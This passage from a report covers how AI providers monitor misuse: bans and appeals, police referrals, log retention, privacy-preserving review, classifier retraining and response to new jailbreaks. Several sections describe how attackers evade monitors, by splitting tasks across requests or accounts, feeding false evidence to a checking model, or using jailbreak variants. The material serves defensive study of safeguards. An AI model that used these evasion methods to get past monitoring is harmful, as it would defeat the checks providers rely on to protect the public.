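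Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and a few weeks later it was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its five biology cases meant harm, and it withheld their names because identifying them could put them at risk. Asking them about their intentions might not have settled the matter. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

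Anthropic could justify the bans without establishing intent. In the two cases about venoms and toxins, for example, it banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules. A rule violation was easier to prove than intent, but bans on this basis also affect people whose research is harmless. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. One account in the biology cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who would all have lost access when the account closed.

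These users needed less explanation than Belo. Anthropic could tell them that they had connected from an unsupported region without revealing which biological details had attracted attention. An appeal could then address checkable facts, such as where the user works and whether the account belongs to a reseller, but it couldn't do much about uncertain intent. A scientist in a supported country who repeatedly triggers the biology classifier would be better served by a route to trusted access than by an appeal. A reseller's customers may get no notice, because the provider notifies whoever opened the account.

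### What appeals can show

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans and won roughly 11% of their appeals. In the previous six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, a success rate of about 3% for appeals.

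The success rate of appeals more than tripled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it got better at recognising them, or that different people appealed. About 0.4% of all bans were reversed, but this doesn't measure how many were wrong. A fraudster who loses a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and someone with a free account may open one with another company instead. Wrongly banned users can also lose their appeals, particularly if they don't know what they have to disprove.

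The EU's Digital Services Act provides a useful standard for notices. A hosting service that suspends someone over content they provided must usually state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which rule it applied and how to challenge the decision. Anthropic publishes reports under the act for certain features of Claude.ai. Belo's notice mentioned automated detection and an appeal, but according to Molina it left out the facts and the specific rule.

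A detailed explanation can teach an abuser what to avoid, so a provider has some reason to be vague. It can reduce that risk by naming the rule and the dates but not the threshold or the exact signal. OpenAI promises less than the European standard, saying only that it "may notify" users with details and reasons.

### Referral to the police

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained why the company hadn't told the police about a ChatGPT user who later carried out the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the user's account, and the company banned it in June 2025 after a human reviewed it. OpenAI didn't contact the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. After the attacker's name became public, the company found that the same person had used a second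 account.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. A case can now qualify for referral even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. A referral might not have prevented the shooting, because the police would still have had to find enough evidence to act. The looser criteria will also lead to more police referrals of people who never intended to hurt anyone.

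A case in Florida turned out better. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) records that OpenAI's system detected a man's detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend and that the company reported it to the FBI. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, he had also told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, and he was repeatedly calling and texting the woman. He pleaded guilty to three charges. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, but the calls and texts gave the police evidence that didn't depend on interpreting a chat.

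The Daily Wire, quoting The Palm Beach Post, reports that the logs a sheriff's deputy reviewed contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's answers. The deputy saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning in the messages. In a less clear case, the model's answers could change how the messages read, for example by showing that a violent message was part of a story the model had been helping to write.

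Human review can also make the opposite mistake from the one in the Belo case. In a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI suspended a man's account after an alert about mass-casualty weapons, then restored it after human review. Police later arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats. These are a plaintiff's claims, but they show why a provider should look into reversed decisions as well as upheld ones.

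A mistaken referral can do far more damage than a mistaken ban. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article about requiring companies to report serious online threats, warns that an unexpected police visit can startle people and escalate into serious harm, so it recommends that experts screen each case first. The legal consequences can be severe even without a visit. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, citing The Verge, says a Florida woman whose messages Anthropic reported to the police faces up to 15 years in prison under the state's law on written threats.

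### What a provider needs to keep

A reviewer needs the conversation to judge an alert, and again if the user appeals. An investigator looking for linked accounts also needs records of older activity, and the police may ask for records months later. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to prevent harm. The logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results.

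A provider that deletes records after 30 days can miss slow misuse. In the earlier example of a project split into eight requests, all eight together raised the chance that the user was an attacker to about one in 390. If the user sends one request a week, a 30-day record holds at most five, and the chance only reaches about one in 3,100. The provider could keep the suspicion scores longer than the text, but a reviewer can't tell from a score alone whether the alert was right.

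Retention limits also affect appeals. If a provider flags a conversation on day 25 and the user appeals on day 35, the text may be gone unless the alert stopped its deletion. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days and then deletes them. For this reason, it makes an exception for those that are part of a safety investigation or that the law requires it to keep.

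Anthropic introduced this rule with Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company wanted to detect stolen customer credentials and misuse spread across sessions and accounts. Forrester reports that the rule overrode existing agreements to retain no data, and that Anthropic logs human access to the stored data.

Stored prompts can contain medical records, legal advice, business plans and source code. The longer a provider keeps them, the more are exposed if someone breaks in or an employee abuses their access. Many regulated companies also restrict who may read certain information, so the provider's reviewers may not be allowed to see it.

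### Monitoring without reading the customer's data

In August 2026 OpenAI proposed a way around this conflict. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing for API customers. For customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI doesn't keep, its safety systems previously had to judge each exchange by itself. The new system works like this:

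1. The customer stores the content on infrastructure it controls. In another version, OpenAI stores it in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys.
2. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity.
4. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it.
5. If the customer wants to appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

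Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. But Anthropic has since announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, then send alerts to the customer. The current options differ in where the data stays and who may read it:

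| Arrangement | Where the content stays | Human review of flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | With OpenAI for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | With the customer | The customer |
| OpenAI, private retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | None by OpenAI unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, safety retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | OpenAI |
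| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, default | With Anthropic for at least 30 days | Anthropic, which logs the access |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | With the customer, if it chooses | The customer |

Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI may, after written notice, move particular customers to safety retention for some models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under every arrangement, it also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that it can review them manually, because the law requires it to report such material. Anthropic temporarily lets eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention while it introduces the new system, but still runs its real-time classifiers on their traffic.

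Sending alerts to the customer works well if an employee is misusing the model or a thief has stolen a key. A bank would want to investigate both, and its staff know far more about the context than Anthropic does. But if the customer is responsible for the misuse, the alerts can help it avoid detection. The operator of the biology platform would have learned from them which requests to disguise. OpenAI's version gives some protection against this because OpenAI also gets a signal and can act on it. Both companies also restrict who can use these arrangements, so they rely partly on the initial check to keep out customers who would misuse the model.

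Mistakes are harder to correct when the provider can't read the evidence. If Private Safety Processing wrongly flagged a company like Belo, OpenAI would see the alert's category and severity but couldn't tell that it was false. The company would have to find the relevant exchanges and decide whether it could legally share them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on these systems, lists appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

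### Clio and summaries of many conversations

Providers can also study misuse without having staff read individual conversations. Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described one method in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and notes features such as its topic and language, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. The system turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones together.
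3. A model gives each group a title and description. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and another check looks for private information that remains.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad subject such as programming to a narrower one.

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with about 5% for random guessing. Real conversations can be messier, so this result probably overstates Clio's accuracy somewhat. To test privacy, the researchers had Claude grade how much identifying information remained after each step, and it found almost none in the final descriptions. But Claude also wrote the summaries, so when grading it may overlook the same details it missed when summarising.

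Clio has also revealed a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation had looked like a violation, but the conversations did as a group, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Authorised staff had to be able to trace the group back to individual accounts to do this, so this use of Clio offers less privacy than its use for public statistics.

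The minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare misuse. If a group must include 100 accounts to appear, a plot by three people won't show up, however dangerous it is. Clio also has to process conversations to summarise them, and Anthropic excluded organisations with zero-retention agreements. Clio can therefore help a provider decide what to look for, but it can't replace the records a reviewer needs to judge a particular alert.

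Anthropic adapted the idea in 2025 to monitor models that operate a computer. That system summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal activity such as a click farm, where each click is harmless by itself. Anthropic also used Clio for its Economic Index, a study of which work tasks people give to Claude. In 2025, Daogao Liu and colleagues at Google proposed an alternative called Urania. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to set a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Clio has no such guarantee, but Urania's noise makes small groups even harder to see than they are in Clio.

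### Legal duties on logs in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, but those duties don't apply yet. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under *Article 19*, providers of these systems must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. The appliedAI Institute explains that organisations using the systems have a similar six-month duty under Article 26(6).

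These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement is December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it is August 2, 2028.

The duties depend on what a system is for. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk just because someone could use it to plan a cyberattack, so these articles wouldn't require its provider to keep every conversation. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document and report serious incidents, but it doesn't specify how long to keep prompts.

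From December 2027, a company that sells software that ranks job applicants using another developer's language model will need six months of logs, so it can't rely on a model developer that deletes its own after 30 days. The company may not have to store every application in those logs, since the act requires records of events that help people trace risks and monitor the system. The time, the software version, the score and any human decision to overrule it might be enough for much of that. EU data protection law also forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, so the company will have to justify each personal detail it includes.

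## How do results from past alerts improve detection?

A reviewer's decision about an alert determines what happens to one account, but the provider can also use it to change the monitor. This feedback loop lets the provider correct mistakes that nobody foresaw and keep up when users and abusers change their behavior.

### From one alert to a new version

Suppose a fraud monitor keeps flagging a charity's fundraising emails. A careful provider would go through eight steps:

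1. The monitor raises an alert on one of the emails.
2. A reviewer reads it and confirms that the charity is real.
3. The reviewer labels the case harmless and notes what may have misled the monitor.
4. Engineers find 200 similar false alerts and change the monitor.
5. They test the new version on old cases with known labels, including real charity scams that the old version caught.
6. They run it on live traffic in a silent trial, in which it scores requests but can't block any.
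7. They release it.
8. They measure how its alerts compare with the old version's, and reviewers start on the new alerts.

Testing a new version of a detector on old cases finds different faults from a silent trial on live traffic. Old cases already have labels, so they can show that a change meant to prevent false alerts on charity emails also lets scams through. Live traffic includes customer behavior too recent to appear in the old cases. A silent trial shows how often the new version would raise an alert, but reviewers have to check a sample of those alerts to estimate how many are correct.

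The trial also has to include enough requests to show a change in the flag rate. A version that flags 0.1% of requests would typically flag between 4 and 16 out of 10,000, so engineers might not notice that the rate had doubled from 0.05%. With a million requests, they would see about 1,000 flags instead of 500. Cunningham and colleagues ran their silent trial for a month.

OpenAI tests new models on past data in a similar way. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had Sol rewrite the final answer in old ChatGPT conversations and used software to count rule violations. To check the method, OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5, whose real violation rates it knew. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. Errors were larger for rarer violations, so rare misuse is the hardest kind to forecast with this method.

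### Three kinds of change

In the fourth step, the engineers can change the monitor in three main ways:

| Change | Typical time | What it can fix | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a threshold | Minutes | Too many or too few alerts | Fewer false alarms mean more misses, and vice versa |
| Add a rule or an example | Hours | One known pattern | It misses variations or catches harmless lookalikes |
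| Retrain the classifier | A day to a few weeks | Mistakes across a whole subject | It causes new mistakes elsewhere |

Moving a threshold is easy to reverse, but it won't help the charity if its emails get the same scores as real scams. A rule could exempt the charity's verified account, but other charities would still have the same problem.

Adding examples works for monitors that look up similar past cases before judging a new one. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for newly published jailbreaks and adds them to its collection weekly or monthly, as the operator prefers. The system treats a dataset's popularity as a sign of quality, which saves reviewers' time. But a popular dataset can still contain wrong labels, which the monitor would then rely on.

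Retraining can teach a classifier to distinguish charities from scammers, but it can also teach it to associate harmless phrases with misuse. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI classifier for hateful, violent and sexual content that sometimes flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. To fix similar mistakes, the researchers added artificial sentences to the training data that made the same negative remark about a group of people in one version and an object, such as a blanket, in another.

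### Drift and resetting the threshold

Drift is change over time in normal use or in misuse that makes a detector less accurate. When normal use changes, a threshold that used to produce a tolerable number of false alarms may produce far too many. The operator can reset it by choosing the score that only a fraction α of recent harmless traffic exceeds:

(number of harmless cases scoring above the threshold) / (number of harmless cases) = α

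Suppose a service has a million harmless conversations a week and accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, so α is 0.001. The operator sorts their scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold just below the 1,000th, at 0.80. The operator then launches a feature that checks software for security flaws. Its users often write about attacks, and the next week 2,000 harmless conversations score above 0.80. The false positive rate has doubled to 0.2%, although the monitor hasn't changed. The 1,000th highest score is now just above 0.86, so raising the threshold to 0.86 brings the rate back to 0.1%.

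Raising the threshold also lets more misuse through. If 90 of 100 known misuse cases score above 0.80 but only 84 score above 0.86, recall falls from 90% to 84%. The change applies to every user, including those who have never used the new feature. If the feature accounts for 50,000 of the conversations and 1,050 of the false alarms, the other 950,000 conversations still have a false positive rate of 0.1%. The operator could keep the threshold at 0.80 for those conversations and set a higher one for the feature alone, then retrain the classifier on examples from the feature so that the two thresholds can be closer together.

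The sample of harmless traffic has to be large. If 0.1% of conversations exceed the threshold, a sample of 10,000 contains only about ten of them, and chance could easily make that six or fourteen. The sample also has to resemble the traffic the monitor will process. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their designs to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats. On Anthropic's live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. An operator who needed exactly 0.1% would have had to set the threshold again on live data.

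Resetting the threshold also assumes that the recent traffic is harmless. If a fraudster sends thousands of high-scoring requests and nobody removes them from the sample, those requests raise the threshold and some of the fraud goes undetected. And if misuse drifts towards lower scores while normal use stays the same, the calculation gives the same threshold, so recall falls but the false positive rate doesn't change.

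### Choosing which cases to label

Reviewers can label only a small part of a service's conversations, so the provider has to choose which ones they review. The conversations where the monitor's classification is most uncertain are a good start. If the monitor gives a conversation a 99% chance of being misuse, the reviewer will usually agree, so the label adds little. A label for a conversation at 50% helps more to locate the boundary between misuse and legitimate use.

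Uncertainty doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do, so reviewers should spend some of their time on cases where an error would do the most harm. These include false alarms with serious consequences, such as suspending a whole company, and possible weapons requests with low scores.

A third group of conversations should be chosen at random. Almost all of them will be harmless, but the sample can reveal misuse that the monitor confidently gives a low score. Such misuse would not appear in the other two groups, and a provider that learned only from alerts would never see it.

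Markov and colleagues used a similar mixture, sending reviewers some random cases, some with high scores and some with scores closest to 50%. To test the approach, they trained one classifier on cases chosen this way and another on randomly chosen cases. Both started with 6,000 labelled examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 samples of real traffic and chose about 2,000 for labelling.

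| Type of content | Share of random cases | Share of selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violent | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

At these rates, 2,000 random cases would contain fewer than one hateful threat on average, while 2,000 selected cases would contain about 13. After three rounds, the classifier trained on selected cases had improved more in every category than the one trained on random cases.

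The researchers also weighted each source by the square root of its size so that the largest sources would not dominate the sample. If one customer sends 10,000 messages and another sends 100, ordinary sampling would pick 100 times as many messages from the first. Square-root weighting would pick only ten times as many, so reviewers see a wider range of uses.

### When reviewers disagree

Labels are useful only if reviewers apply the rules in roughly the same way. Suppose two reviewers disagree on 20% of cases and each case has one right answer. One of the two labels is wrong in each disagreement, so at least 10% of all their labels are wrong. A perfect monitor would score at most 90% accuracy against those labels. If the mistakes follow a pattern, retraining will teach the monitor to repeat them.

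Disagreement on this scale is common. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the samples in a public dataset. Earlier research suggests that people disagree even more. When people relabeled prompts from another public dataset for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5% of the prompts switched between harmful and harmless, though some of those changes presumably corrected careless labels.

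When several people rated the same prompts on a four-point scale, they agreed most on the clearly safe and clearly harmful ones. If a provider sends its most uncertain cases to reviewers, they will probably find many of them hard too, so a single reviewer's label may be little better than chance. Asking three or five people costs more, but it shows whether the case has a clear answer.

Experts don't necessarily give reliable labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), psychiatrists couldn't reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, because they had different ideas of what good treatment involves. Averaging their labels would have hidden that difference. If biologists disagree about a dual-use request for a similar reason, the provider needs to decide on its rule before asking for more labels.

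Markov and colleagues held regular meetings about difficult cases and used them to make the instructions more specific. They also audited the reviewers by checking, for each category, ten cases that reviewers had marked as violations and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. Checking random labels would have been almost useless, because a reviewer who never marked anything as a hateful threat would be right about 99.97% of the time.

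To find examples that had been mislabelled, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged examples whose score contradicted the label and audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, reviewers relabelled all the flagged examples.

### What two months of attacks changed in the stateful monitor

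Brown and colleagues used what they learned from the two-month test mentioned earlier to fix two faults in the monitor that compares requests across accounts. The six testers made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions. They could see the monitor's suspicion scores and how it had grouped their requests, which real attackers normally can't.

One was that the monitor kept ambiguous requests in its memory for too long, which caused many false alarms. Suppose a student working on a security exercise sends the same request five times because the answer keeps failing, and each attempt scores 0.55. The total of 2.75 would exceed a threshold of 2.5, even though the student has asked for only one thing. Many weak suspicions could have the same effect, since 50 different requests scoring 0.06 each add up to 3.

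The researchers made the monitor remove duplicates, rank the remaining requests by suspicion and use only the top few as evidence. The student's five attempts would then count once, for 0.55. If the monitor used the top five, the 50 weak suspicions would count for 0.3.

The other fault was that related requests could be split across neighbouring groups, none of which had enough evidence to trigger a check. The monitor now analyses several related groups together. This makes it more likely to find a scattered attack but also brings in more requests from unrelated users, so the monitor depends on the stricter selection of evidence to limit false alarms.

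Over the two months, the successive versions caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, and 528 of 644 in which they tried to mislead the second model with false evidence. Brown and colleagues don't report the false positive rate before and after the change. All the testers were trying to break the monitor, so their sessions are better evidence of its recall than of how often it would now wrongly flag a real student.

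### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

A provider that discovers a new jailbreak may have only one example to learn from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection so few examples can give. They gave several defences a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak methods, then measured how often new attempts succeeded when they used either the same method or an altered version of it.

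The defences learned from the original examples and from variations written by a language model. For each method, the model made as many as 1,000 attempts to write similar jailbreaks aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers combined the results with harmless conversations. The variations matter because a classifier that sees only one example may learn to recognise its subject instead of the jailbreak technique.

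Researchers used one example of each attack method to retrain a classifier that reads users' requests. This cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Without the extra examples, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them. The researchers reset the retrained classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

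They also had a language model write search patterns to block the attacks, which amounts to adding rules. Patterns written from one example cut the success rate of the same attack methods more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect against altered versions. A provider could use a search pattern as a stopgap for a few hours while it retrains the classifier.

Rapid response only helps after somebody notices the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could later recognise a successful attack from the model's answer. They point out that noticing it later may be too late if one answer can do serious harm. Rapid response is better suited to misuse that requires a long series of answers, because the provider might fix the weakness before the abuser has finished.

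Later researchers tried to detect new jailbreaks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats a request as a possible new jailbreak if it looks unlike the monitor's training data. In tests, it recognised 96% of unfamiliar attacks and needed a median of two updates to block all attempts. However, this method can miss harmful requests that don't look unusual.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found this problem when they compared AdaptiveGuard with a system at the Chinese company Sangfor. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation, because they read like ordinary text. Sangfor's system measures how far each conversation's meaning is from the training data. A conversation counts as unfamiliar if it is farther away than 99% of the training examples, and the system recalculates this threshold after every update. Staff review a group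 of unfamiliar conversations once it contains at least 30. Customers also tell them about gaps, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting through.

Once staff confirm a new threat, the rest is mostly automatic:

1. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless. For gambling, the harmless half includes requests for material that discourages it, so the monitor can't simply learn to block the subject.
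2. The current monitor judges each example eight times. The system keeps every example that it ever gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones.
3. It trains a new monitor from the original base model on these examples and those from earlier rounds. If the result is bad, Sangfor can go back to the previous version.
4. It tests the new monitor on the new threat and on the older ones. It releases the monitor only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any older one.

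An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the remaining one, an attack in a language for which the models couldn't write good examples.

For two of the threats, Ming and colleagues report recall and false positive rates separately:

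| New threat | Recall: original monitor | Recall: updated | False positive rate: original | False positive rate: updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Requests disguised as role play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original monitor missed most of the gambling requests but blocked two-thirds of harmless role play, so updating it mainly improved recall on gambling and reduced false alarms on role play. Keeping some easy examples in the training data also helped. When the researchers trained only on hard ones, the false positive rate for gambling was 8.8%.

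These rates come from test sets, and Sangfor's release rule uses a score that combines precision and recall on those sets. If one conversation in 1,000 were misuse and the 1.5% false positive rate applied to all traffic, only about 6% of alerts would be correct. The false positive rate on unrelated conversations is probably lower. A silent trial could measure that rate, which the release rule doesn't include.

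### OpenAI's cycle of reproducing, fixing and retesting

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI tries to reproduce it, then fixes the weakness and runs the attack again. Reproducing it shows that the attack works reliably and gives engineers a test for the fix. This process reduced the success rate of the best jailbreak found by OpenAI's own automated search from 10% to zero.

Four outside organisations began testing the GPT-5.6 safeguards on June 3, 2026, and continued for more than a month while OpenAI changed the system in response. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the July launch. The UK AI Security Institute still found new universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests. Fixing each reported jailbreak didn't remove what made the next one possible, although it may have made the next one take longer to find.

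A fix can also stop working when developers later change the model or the monitor. OpenAI therefore reran all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods for GPT-6 Astra, a practice software developers call regression testing. OpenAI also has a team on call around the clock for new reports and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

Tests built from past failures can make progress look greater than it is. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a different 10% of attacks. If the developer builds a test from the first model's failures, the first model scores zero and the second scores about 90% or more. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI warns that older models are expected to score lower on its fixed set of jailbreaks because it designed the attacks to beat those models. To check that Astra had learned more than the attacks in its training,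 OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacking model that was not used in that training. Astra still refused at high rates, which is better evidence of broader learning than success on old attacks alone.

### Appeals and bounties as sources of labels

User appeals mainly help a provider find false alarms. Each of the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed in the first half of 2026 could supply an example of an account it should have left alone, often with the user's explanation of what they were doing. These explanations may reveal a pattern, such as a course whose students all triggered the same alert.

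A rejected appeal is a much weaker label, because wrongly banned users sometimes lose their appeals. Successful appeals can also be wrong, and if a provider automatically trained its monitor on them, a persuasive fraudster could cause the monitor to miss fraud. Ming and colleagues similarly keep a person at the start of Sangfor's process to make the system harder to corrupt with false reports.

Bounty programmes, which pay people for finding weaknesses, mainly supply examples of misuse that went undetected. Peng and colleagues suggest that these programmes may help a provider learn of new jailbreaks in time to respond. The payment also influences what people look for, so Anthropic's bounties for getting a model to answer weapons questions supply almost no examples of fraud.

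To use some bounty results as a test, a provider also has to keep them out of training. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on 7,000 exchanges, all from people whose attempts had never been used in training. A random selection of attempts would have been a less strict test, because people tend to reuse their own tricks and the probe could have done well by recognising the habits of testers in its training data.

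## How can a service estimate what its detectors miss?

Nearly all the labels a service collects come from alerts. If its monitor fails to flag a scam email, no reviewer reads it, so nobody records the mistake. The service can therefore calculate precision from its own records, but not recall. Precision may rise while the monitor catches less misuse.

### The selective-labels problem

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In bail decisions, one of their examples, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that person, so it has no such record for people who stayed in jail.

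D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether a program could improve on its loan officers' decisions. When an officer had approved a loan that the program would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. But there was no repayment record to show whether the program would have been right to approve a loan that an officer had refused.

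Reviewers label the conversations that a misuse monitor flags. A service can use these labels to test a higher threshold, because reviewers have already judged every alert that would remain. The labels help much less with a lower threshold or a new classifier, which can flag conversations that no one has reviewed. Suppose a new classifier flags 1,000 old conversations, of which reviewers have already judged 700 and confirmed 80 as misuse. Any number of the other 300 could be misuse, so the classifier's precision is somewhere between 8% and 38%.

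This problem is easier to fix for an AI service than in lending or bail. The service can usually go back and read the 300 conversations if it still has them, whereas a lender can't go back and grant the loans it refused. However, reading a conversation doesn't always reveal what the user intended.

### How retraining can narrow what a monitor catches

Suppose a service's traffic each month includes 60 scam emails and 40 fake job applications. Its monitor is good at spotting the emails and bad at spotting the applications. When engineers retrain it, they use the reviewers' labels for flagged conversations and assume that everything else is harmless. These invented counts show what could happen:

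| | Original monitor | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam emails caught (of 60) | 48 | 50 | 51 |
| Fake applications caught (of 40) | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms | 240 | 66 | 34 |
| Precision | 20% | 45% | 60% |
| Recall | 60% | 54% | 51% |

The first retraining uses 12 fake applications labeled "misuse" and 28 labeled "harmless", so the classifier learns that such applications are usually harmless. After the second retraining, it misses every fake application.

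The service sees its precision triple. It doesn't know that there were 60 emails and 40 applications, so it can't tell that recall has fallen. It may notice that it no longer catches any fake applications, but conclude that the fraudsters have given up.

Leaving unflagged conversations out of the training data avoids the false labels, but the classifier then learns nothing from the applications it missed. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports simulations of a similar situation, in which researchers had outcomes only for cases that a person chose to investigate, as with calls to child maltreatment hotlines. Performance across all cases fell for every method except one that relied on the human decisions, which were available for every case.

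### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will happen from records of past crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that a simple version of this process can send all the patrols to one area, even if another has almost as much crime.

Their model is an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in areas A and B. Each day, the police draw a ball to decide which area to visit, then put it back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and true crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

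n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

The number of past records therefore matters as much as the crime rate. If a visit to area A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to area B has an 11% chance, the police eventually send every patrol to B. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on how many records each area starts with. With equal rates and one starting record per area, every split is equally likely.

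Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. When they compared two areas with many recorded incidents, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of the force to the first area, but the model sent 100% there.

Reports from residents reduce the problem, because they can come from areas the police didn't visit, but they don't remove it. Suppose the daily rates are 10% and 30%, and the software weights residents' reports and police discoveries equally. The quieter area should get 25% of patrols, but by the researchers' formula it gets about 18%.

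Ensign and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to discoveries from areas the police visit often. If the police spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and both have a 10% daily crime rate, they will find about nine crimes in A and one in B. Dividing each count by the share of days spent there gives 10 for both areas (9/0.9 and 1/0.1). The researchers apply this weighting by randomly discarding records, which lets a police force correct the data without changing its prediction software. In their simulations, the corrected estimates settled around the true rates.

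The comparison with misuse detection works well if a service assigns reviewers according to how many cases each topic produced last month. If 90% of reviews concern phishing, most confirmed cases will be phishing, even if romance scams are just as common. The service may then assign still more reviewers to phishing.

But the urn model counts only discovered crimes, whereas reviewers also record harmless cases. A service can therefore see that nine cases in 90 reviews is the same rate as one case in ten reviews, and it can avoid the runaway effect as long as it keeps reviewing both topics. It can also reread old conversations, whereas police can't go back and patrol a past day. However, the model holds crime rates fixed, and real abusers may move to whatever a service has stopped checking. The proof is also about where to send patrols, so it doesn't show that retraining a classifier will always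 narrow what it catches.

### Checking conversations at random

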